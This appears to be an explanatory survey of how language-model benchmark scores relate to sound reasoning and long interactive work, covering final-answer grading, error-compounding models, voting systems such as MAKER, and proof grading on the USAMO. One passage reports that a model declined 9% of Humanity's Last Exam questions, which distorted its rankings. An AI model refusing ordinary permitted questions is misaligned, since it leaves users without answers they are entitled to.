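# How well language-model benchmark scores reflect step-by-step and interactive competence

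## What a benchmark score measures and what people infer from it

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to text. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. The best-known benchmarks resemble exams, with hundreds or thousands of separate questions that each have one right answer. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and policymakers use them as a guide to what the model can do.

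Most of these tests check only the final answer, so a score is a count of answers that match the expected ones. People infer from it that a model which reached the right answer used correct steps, for instance that a correct result in mathematics rests on a valid argument. They also infer that a model which does well on separate questions will do well on long, open-ended work, where it has to use tools, respond to feedback and deal with other people. Either inference can fail while the other holds. A model might reason flawlessly on written problems and still handle a customer badly. Another might reason carelessly but complete a long task because its tools reported each mistake in time to fix it.

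### From question to score

Humanity's Last Exam is a convenient example because its makers have published the whole procedure. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the exam's 2,500 questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, mostly academics and holders of graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

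Software called the harness sends the model each question with a prompt, the written instructions for the reply. Here the model must give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The harness may also give the model tools and memory. Another language model, o3-mini, grades the reply here. The organisers instruct it to extract the final answer and compare it with the key, without solving the problem itself. The explanation does not affect the score, which is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer matches the key.

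With one attempt per question, that percentage is pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. Other tests use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and a few use pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measures, pass@1 and pass@k, hide unreliability.

A benchmark score describes a model under particular settings, which can change the result substantially. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* when it could only reason and 64.7% when it also had web search and code execution, according to a web page on the exam. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of effort and got scores from 35 to 58 on its composite index. The highest score cost about ten times as much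 per task as the lowest. The set of questions can also vary. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* covers only the 2,158 questions without images. Scores also depend on how testers treat refusals. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the exam's questions. Across several benchmarks, it ranked at or near the top when another model answered the refused questions in its place, and much lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

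### What the grader looks at

Final-answer grading scores only the model's final answer and ignores how the model reached it. Graders can use an answer key when a question has one short correct answer. For programming tasks, they use unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code and check its output against the expected output, and any code that passes counts as correct.

Rubrics suit work that has many acceptable versions. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as whether a legal memo mentions a particular liability, and a person or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) checks the work against each one. In human review, an expert reads the whole piece and can object to things nobody thought to list. In step-level grading, the grader scores each intermediate step of a solution for correctness and justification.

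Five of the nine tests in the current Artificial Analysis index show the range. Their details come from *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods.

| Test | Tasks | What the model hands in | How the grader scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | A short answer | A model compares it with the key |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Work done through a computer's command line | Test suite, pass or fail |
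| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Changes to open-source software | Tests, plus a rubric with a model judge; failing any blocking check scores zero |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | A free-form answer about a long document | Model judge with a rubric, all-or-nothing |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Files from an office project | Rubric and head-to-head comparison |

Matching answers against a key has long been the default. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found exact matching in 81.3% of them and human ratings in 13.0%. The reasons are mostly practical. Comparing two short strings costs almost nothing, while an expert charges by the hour and may need several hours to grade a hard proof. The same answer also gets the same grade every time, so a laboratory can rerun the test on a new model and compare its score with earlier ones.

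Automatic grading can also provide a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. A program that checks answers can assign millions of rewards, far more than a panel of experts could. Knowing which rewards are useful is much harder. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows far better how to raise scores than how to build meaningful tests at the frontier. Ease of grading also affects what benchmarks ask. Humanity's Last Exam prohibited open-ended questions and required short answers so that software could grade them.

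### Two errors that cancel

Final-answer grading doesn't check the intermediate steps. For example, suppose a model is asked how much Ana and Ben earned together if Ana worked 14 hours at $30 an hour and Ben worked 16 hours at $35 an hour, and it makes a mistake in each multiplication.

| Step | Correct working | Model's working | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: 14 × 30 | 420 | 440 | +20 |
| Ben: 16 × 35 | 560 | 540 | −20 |
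| Total | 980 | 980 | 0 |

The model adds the two wrong products correctly, and their errors cancel, giving the correct answer of 980. A final-answer grader awards full marks, as it would for correct working. A step-level grader would mark both multiplications wrong and the addition right. This is an unsound correct solution, meaning that the final answer is right but at least one step it rests on is wrong or unjustified.

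Mistakes rarely cancel exactly like this, which is a fair point in favour of final-answer grading. If the answer can be any number, most mistakes produce a wrong one, and over a thousand questions such luck adds little to the score. But there are easier ways to reach a right answer by wrong steps. On a question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five. A false rule may also happen to work in a particular case. Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but striking out the two threes in 13/36 gives 1/6, which is wrong. A model may also reproduce the answer from its training text and write a justification to fit.

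When a model answered a draft question for Humanity's Last Exam correctly but with faulty reasoning, the Center for AI Safety and its partners encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices. They took this precaution while the test was being written. Once the test was in use, the grader could not act on faulty reasoning, so someone has to read the models' working to find out how common it is.

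### The same errors as actions

Suppose the job goes to an agent, a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and receiving the results. It is told to pay Ana and Ben for their hours, so the two products that were only intermediate steps on the exam are now bank transfers. With the same two slips, the agent sends Ana $440, which is $20 too much, and Ben $540, which is $20 too little. If it also writes these amounts into the accounts file, next month's payroll starts from wrong figures. The total paid is still $980, so an automatic test that checked only the closing balance would pass the agent too.

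An open-ended interactive task is work with no single answer key, done over many actions or turns in which the model must respond to tools, feedback or people. Even the small payroll job has several features that an exam question lacks:

- The instructions are incomplete. Nobody told the agent whether Ben's rate includes tax, and it has to ask, look it up or guess.
- Feedback arrives along the way. The bank may reject a transfer, or Ana may write that she worked 15 hours.
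- The situation changes, partly because of what the agent does. The balance falls with each payment, and a colleague may have paid one of the invoices in the meantime.
- Some actions are irreversible. A wrong line in a draft is easy to delete, but money sent to the wrong account may never come back.
- Often there is no key to mark against. If Ben complains, many different replies would do and many would not.

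Interactive work can also make mistakes easier to catch. An agent making payments can compare the bank's confirmation with the timesheet and catch its own mistake before the second payment, whereas a model sitting an exam without tools can check its answer only against its own working. A model's exam score could therefore overstate or understate how well it would do on the job.

### Construct validity

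Psychologists have faced a similar problem for decades, because they cannot observe a personality trait directly and need some reason to believe that a questionnaire measures it. The degree to which a test measures what people claim it measures is called construct validity, an idea that goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, treating a good score on mathematics problems as mathematical reasoning ability. Users care about the ability because they need it for tasks such as doing their taxes.

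Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, which makes it easier to see where an inference goes beyond the evidence. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems, but ask for more clarity when people use the result to make claims about logical reasoning. They also note that for many phenomena the process matters as much as the answer. Exact match doesn't measure the process, because it checks only the final answer.

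Fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses tests that company laboratories released without peer review.

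There is still a reasonable case for treating a score as more than a count of correct answers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests some shared ability. Kearns analyzed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of model scores, and found that the dominant shared factor in the usual statistical model appears to be a stand-in for language-model size. Estimates from a new statistical model that separated size from ability predicted scores on held-out tests better than an existing method based on size trends. Scores therefore carry over to some extent, but the held-out tests were also sets of short questions, so this is not evidence that scores carry over to long interactive work.

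### Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the exam have risen quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in January 2025 with 3,000 questions, which the organisers later cut to 2,500. They accepted only questions that leading models of the time failed, so the low first scores were partly by design: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1, and 8.5% for DeepSeek R1, which was tested only on the questions without images. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gave that model's score as 74.2%.

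The 74.2% comes from a run with tools, while the early scores come from runs without them. Tools added about eight points for Mythos Preview, but it scored 56.8% without them, far above any score from early 2025, so most of the rise is not due to tools. Developers of later models have had access to the public questions, and experts dispute an estimated 15% of the answers. HLE-Diamond, the refined version in the table above, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led on it in October 2026 with 68%, scoring 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge.

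The Center for AI Safety and its partners wrote that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but would not alone suggest that a model can do research autonomously. Anthropic's published results support this caution. Claude Fable 5.1 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the exam by 65.6% to 57.2%, but trailed it by 17.9% to 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of remote-work projects. Someone who knew only the exam scores would have guessed the wrong order on the projects, though the gap there is small and this is only one pair of models. Fable 5.2 came first on both tests, with 41.3% on the projects.

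### How far test design has moved

More researchers now test models on the work itself instead of inferring how well they would do it from how well they answer questions. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) used a language model to read and label 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or substantially updated a benchmark. The table compares papers from the first eight months of 2024 with those from the same months of 2026. A paper can count in more than one row.

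| Share of benchmark papers that | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| test agents | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| include interaction, with feedback that depends on the model's actions | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| use a fixed collection of tasks or starting states | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| score against a reference answer or metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| score by running code or checking the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| score with a model judge | 25.8% | 40.3% |
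| score with human judges | 9.8% | 4.7% |

The share of papers that test agents has tripled in two years, but more than 70% of the 2026 papers were still labelled as having no interaction. The use of fixed task collections has held steady because a fixed task can still be interactive. Asuka-Bench, one of Wang's examples, has 50 set web-development tasks but lets the agent revise its site after feedback from a browser. The use of human judging has fallen by half.

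Wang checked 100 sampled papers by hand and found that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure how accurate the labels were. If 5% of the labels in each year were wrong, and every error exaggerated the rise in agent tests, the true rise would still be about nine percentage points. The survey also counts proposed benchmarks, including those that nobody else ever ran.

At least one widely reported index has taken this change further. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the top models had little room left to improve, and added AA-Briefcase, whose projects represent several weeks of office work. Since October, tests in which the model uses tools have made up 70% of the index's weight and HLE-Diamond 10%.

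Testing agents does not by itself show whether their steps were right. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents but uses final-answer grading, since a test suite decides whether each task passes. AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out business processes across simulated office software, partly checks the steps. According to Artificial Analysis, an agent that breaks one of a task's guardrails gets no credit for that task, even if it met the objectives.

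## Theory: how small step errors affect answers and long tasks

In the payroll example, two wrong products added up to the right total. The number of such solutions that could go undetected in a benchmark score depends on how often flawed working still reaches the right answer, and simple algebra gives the exact relation. Similar algebra shows how fast small errors accumulate over a long task, though that result rests on assumptions that researchers have since tested.

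### From accuracy to soundness

Let s be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, with every step right and justified. If the answer key is right, a sound solution always earns its mark. Let g be the chance that an unsound solution hits the right answer anyway. Accuracy, A, is then the sound solutions plus the lucky part of the rest:

A = s + (1 − s)g

Solving for s gives:

s = (A − g) / (1 − g)

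For a model with 80% accuracy, g = 0.25 gives s = 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73, and about one in twelve of its right answers comes from unsound working. With g = 0.5, s falls to 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, and the share of right answers that come from unsound working rises to one in four. This share is smaller when accuracy is very high. At 95% accuracy, s is 0.9 even with g = 0.5.

A blind guess among four options gives g = 0.25, and a model that can first rule out two of them has g = 0.5. If the question asks for a free numerical answer instead, g falls towards zero for arithmetic slips but much less for missing justification. Someone who works out three small cases, spots a pattern and never proves it will often write down the right number, so g can be high on competition mathematics even when the answer can't be guessed blind.

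Final-answer scores alone don't determine g, which can differ between models. A model with 82% accuracy and g = 0.5 has s = 0.64, while one with 80% accuracy and g = 0.25 has s = 0.73. The second model reasons soundly more often despite its lower score.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then p^n, and the number of steps a model can complete with probability q is ln q / ln p.

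| Success per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 | All of 1,000 | Length that 80% of runs survive | Length that 50% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

The models in the last two rows would score within a point of each other on a benchmark of single steps, but on long tasks one of them gets through ten times as many steps as the other before failing.

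The two formulas can be combined. If a question takes ten steps at p = 0.97, about 74% of solutions are sound, and with g = 0.25 the score is about 80%. If it takes a hundred steps, fewer than 5% are sound, but the score is still 29% because accuracy can't fall below g. A multiple-choice score therefore understates how often long reasoning fails.

Models can complete much longer tasks if they repair their errors. If a model repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). At p = 0.99, repairing half the errors doubles the task length that half of runs complete successfully, from 69 steps to about 138, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 693. In practice r varies from step to step, and it is lower where an action is irreversible.

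The plain p^n model assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally likely to fail, and that no error gets corrected. Each assumption has been disputed for years.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, used the compounding model to object to language models in general. Such models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes a slide that gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance that any one token leaves the set of correct answers. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, though he goes on to say that the drift is exponential.

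Fridman asked whether an answer that has gone wrong might return to the truth, because the truth is well represented in the training text. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people will ask, but that the rest include too many different questions to cover. His reply gives a reason to expect a high e on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't show that a model stays wrong after it makes an error.

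Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the error model. With a per-token error rate e of 0.1%, half of all outputs would contain an error by about 700 tokens. To get half of its 10,000-token solutions right, a model would need an e of about 0.007%. Miranda instead proposes a chain with two states, on track and off track, in which the model has some chance of recovering at each step. If it has a 1% chance of leaving the track and a 20% chance of returning at each step, it is on track about 95% of the time however long it runs (0.20/0.21 ≈ 0.95). Miranda proposes testing which curve fits systems with a checker, such as the proof language Lean, but has not yet reported results.

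A forum reply, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, makes the same point based on ordinary use. A model working through a problem may write a wrong answer and then replace it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as well as rise. The theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) rules this out by assumption, because under its measure of distance from the correct output, later tokens can never undo an earlier error.

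There is some direct evidence that agents can recover from errors. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two random bits in models' weights in more than 4,300 agent runs. They found that agents could recover from the faulty outputs and finish their tasks correctly, with some overhead. A few faults caused subtle but meaningful errors while the agent otherwise behaved normally. The results show that r is not always 0, but not how often agents repair their own reasoning mistakes, because hardware faults are a special kind of error.

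The assumption that all tokens are equally risky is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. It cites an estimate that about 9% of tokens are key. If only key tokens can go wrong, and each does so 1% of the time, a 1,000-token answer is right about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carries that risk. Accuracy still decays exponentially with length, though, and falls to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, as it might if an answer states its main facts early and then elaborates. That seems plausible for an essay but much less so for a long calculation.

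Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, raise a different objection. LeCun's argument assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor whose small errors accumulate. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple planning task on which two kinds of network failed to learn an accurate predictor. They also found preliminary evidence that training the model to predict several tokens ahead solves the problem. Shortening the answer would not solve it, because the problem is in p itself.

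Early experiments seemed to support the pessimists. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), which predates today's reasoning models, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from those of smaller subproblems. They drew each problem as a graph of dependent steps and found that accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew. They argued that the models matched fragments of working they had seen in training, and that errors in the fragments compounded. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) instead attributes such errors to imprecision in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier tokens, when a task contains many similar tokens. Its formula for the error rate matched observations in several cases, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm.

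### Execution with the plan supplied

A long task can fail because the model chose a bad plan, lacked a fact or slipped while carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task in which only slips should matter. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model therefore gets the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the sequence of words. If "apple" is 23 and "grape" is −41, the right replies are 23 and then −18.

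They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were near perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. For p^15 to fall below one half, the average success per step must be below about 95.5%, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the task needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

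Sinha and colleagues also measured whether each single update was right, regardless of whether the total before it was. This accuracy fell over successive turns, which could be because long conversations are hard for the models in general or because their own earlier mistakes make them worse. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone reduces it. It fell further when the history contained more errors. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because training rewards a model for continuing text in the way it has gone so far. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect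 at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one.

A simple formula in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates how such an effect could grow. If each expected earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the error rate, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean history. With q = 0.1% and c = 0.05, the error rate at step 50 is about 1.1%, eleven times the starting rate. Nobody has fitted the formula to data.

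Self-conditioning starts only after a model's first mistake, so it can't change the outcome of tasks where one mistake means failure. It therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B lost half its error-free runs so early. It matters on tasks that allow recovery, because it makes another error more likely when the model needs to repair the last one. In the notation above, it lowers p after an error and probably r too.

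Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning and write out their working before they answer, behaved differently. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training may direct a model towards completing the task rather than continuing the text, and the setup removes the working from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. The second reason has some support, since hiding older turns from ordinary models also helped. Hiding them works here because only the latest total matters, but on many real jobs the agent needs the older material.

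Other remedies helped less. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals improved Gemma3's results at first, but it then filled its context window. The Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

The last experiment gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even very large models failed beyond about six words. With it, the results were far apart:

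| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Error rate per step if p^n held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column is only a conversion, but it shows that a short test would reveal little, since GPT-5 would score 99.99% on single additions and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95%. These models date from 2025, so the numbers are not a guide to current models.

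Sinha and colleagues' task is adding up numbers, which is very different from office work, and they say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. Their main score also gives a model no credit for later correcting its mistakes. To see whether self-conditioning occurs elsewhere, they read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct on such tasks is subjective.

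A second set of experiments tested directly whether step errors are independent. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat one simple operation many times without tools, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Independent errors at a constant rate would make accuracy decay exponentially with length. Instead, on all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high up to some length, between 7 and 344 operations, and then dropped sharply. One curve that fits is exp(−βNα^(N−1)), where N is the length, β the basic error rate and α a factor slightly above 1. With β = 0.0001 and α = 1.03, accuracy is 83% at length 100 and under 0.1% at length 200. A constant error rate that gave 83% at length 100 would give 69% at length 200.

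Extrapolating from short tasks can thus be too optimistic even when the short-task scores are accurate. The results don't show whether errors become more frequent late in an answer or whether longer problems are harder from the first letter, because several other curves fit about equally well and length here refers to the whole problem.

### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a human would need. The paper used results on 170 mostly technical tasks from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate (in survival analysis, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far) is constant per minute of human time. Each agent would then have a half-life, T50,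 which is the length of task it completes half the time, and its chance of success on a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/T50). Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For 99% reliability, it predicts about one seventieth of the 50% length. METR's estimates of the 80% and 50% lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close given the noise. The model fit human results less well. People succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

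In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which the hazard falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. κ was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% length of one hour, the 99% length is about 52 seconds under a constant hazard and about 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. A third type of curve fits slightly better still and gives a 99% length twenty times that of the Weibull. Ord concluded that the 99% lengths are deeply uncertain.

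The retraction may have gone too far. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show that hazards fall during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, with constant hazards throughout. It succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 6% success at eight hours, but the mixture gives 25%, since nearly all of those successes come from the easier tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

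Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the explanations. Under a constant hazard, a model is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a 30-minute task as once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. Zhao showed that the single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long if the hazard falls, and less than twice as long if it rises. In METR's two public data releases, no model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In the newer release, they did so for nine of the ten most capable models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks with directly measured human times.

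These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that attempts are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that tasks which take people longer are harder for the agents by more than the extra time suggests. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same task at several lengths, as Sinha's and Hou's groups did with toy problems. For now, the half-life model is a reasonable rule of thumb near the 50% mark, but a poor basis for promising 99% reliability.

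### Error correction over a million steps

A system can still correct errors as it goes if p can't be raised to 1. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, corrected errors this way in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had managed about six disks, or 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

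Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh model call that receives only what it needs for that move, which keeps old errors and long histories out of the prompt. It samples answers until one is ahead of every other by m votes, and throws away badly formatted replies because they tend to go with bad reasoning. If the right move has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability:

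1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the whole puzzle is solved correctly about a third of the time. A lead of four raises that success rate to 99%. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, and relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough. This result is the clearest case against treating p^n as a limit on what a system built from language models can do, but it is little evidence of what one model can do unaided.

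*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of samples each step needs for voting grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if each step has ten possible wrong answers and the whole task may fail at most 1% of the time, a million-step task needs only about 1.5 times as many samples per step as a thousand-step task.

Voting works reliably only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If a model picks the right move 40% of the time and one particular wrong move 60% of the time, voting until one move leads by four votes selects the right one only 16% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further. *LEAD* (2026) found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. On a few hard steps, the models kept making the same mistake, so more votes only confirmed it. Combining evidence across neighbouring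 steps succeeded on some runs where step-by-step voting failed. But on a larger version of the puzzle, GPT-5.2's votes agreed on a wrong move so often that the standard number of votes would have left accuracy near zero.

Someone also has to divide the task into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues took that division as given. It is easy for the Towers of Hanoi. In the payroll job, several copies of a model could vote on 16 × 35, but voting can't establish whether Ben's rate includes tax if none of the copies has been given that information.

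Dividing a task into smaller pieces isn't always better either, because information can get lost each time one call hands over to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares this loss with the errors that come from long histories. In one of its numerical examples, the error rate per step rises from 2% towards 20% as the history grows, and handoff losses are high. Five-step pieces start to beat a single long run when the task reaches nine steps, and two-step pieces when it reaches 26. One-step pieces, which MAKER uses, don't beat the single run at any length up to 2,000 steps.

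## Mathematicians grade complete proofs

Final-answer scores can't measure how often a model reaches a right answer through unsound reasoning, so someone has to read the working. Mathematicians have done this mainly with proof problems, where graders mark the argument itself.

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the top national contest for American high-school students, shows how much easier it can be to find an answer than to prove it. Contestants had to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients for n (1, 2, 1 when n = 2) is divisible by n + 1 for every n. When n = 2, dividing the sum by 3 gives (2 + 2^k)/3, which is 4/3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2, 10/3 for k = 3 and 6 for k = 4. No odd k works for n = 2, so a contestant who tries this case will probably guess that the answer is all even numbers, which is correct. That guess would earn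 full marks in an answer-only contest, but USAMO contestants also had to prove that every even k works for every n. Of eleven models that graders had tested by mid-2025, none averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

### How graders mark a proof

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) reported that result in *Proof or Bluff?*. They used the olympiad scale, on which each solution earns 0 to 7 points, with partial credit for significant progress. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so they wrote one from solutions that their graders had checked. Problem 1, for example, is to prove that every digit of n^k in base 2n exceeds a given number d once the odd number n is large enough. A solution earns one point for a formula that gives each digit, three for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound, two for the bound, and one for naming a large enough threshold for n. The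 last point also requires a proof that n^k has at most k digits.

The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each problem independently. Each model attempted all six problems four times. The graders did not know which model had written which solution, although anonymity was incomplete for five models that the group added later.

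### The 2025 results

Petrov and colleagues ran the first models within hours of the problems' release in March 2025, so those models could not have trained on them. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 attempts earned full marks. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released in late May scored highest, at 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%. The top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

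Models of the same generation did very well when only the answer counted. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that tests models on new math contests. One of these is the 2025 AIME, a qualifying contest for the USAMO. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5%, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants.

Some of the gap between 87.5% and 25% arises because USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems. A model with no idea how to solve a problem usually fails under either kind of grading. The two scores therefore aren't enough to estimate g, the chance that an unsound solution still reaches the right answer. The graders' notes are more informative because they list the first mistake in each failed solution under one of four headings.

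| Type of error | Example from the 2025 solutions |
|---|---|
| Flawed logic | Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one index and then used it for all of them |
| Unjustified assumption | o3-mini assumed, wrongly, that a point lay outside a circle |
| Wrong strategy | Most models argued that Bob wins a two-player game in which Alice has a winning strategy |
| Algebra or arithmetic | DeepSeek-R1 miscalculated a sum of binomial coefficients |

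Flawed logic was the most common error. The models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic, except for the original DeepSeek-R1. The graders therefore mostly found the kind of error that is hardest to detect with an answer key.

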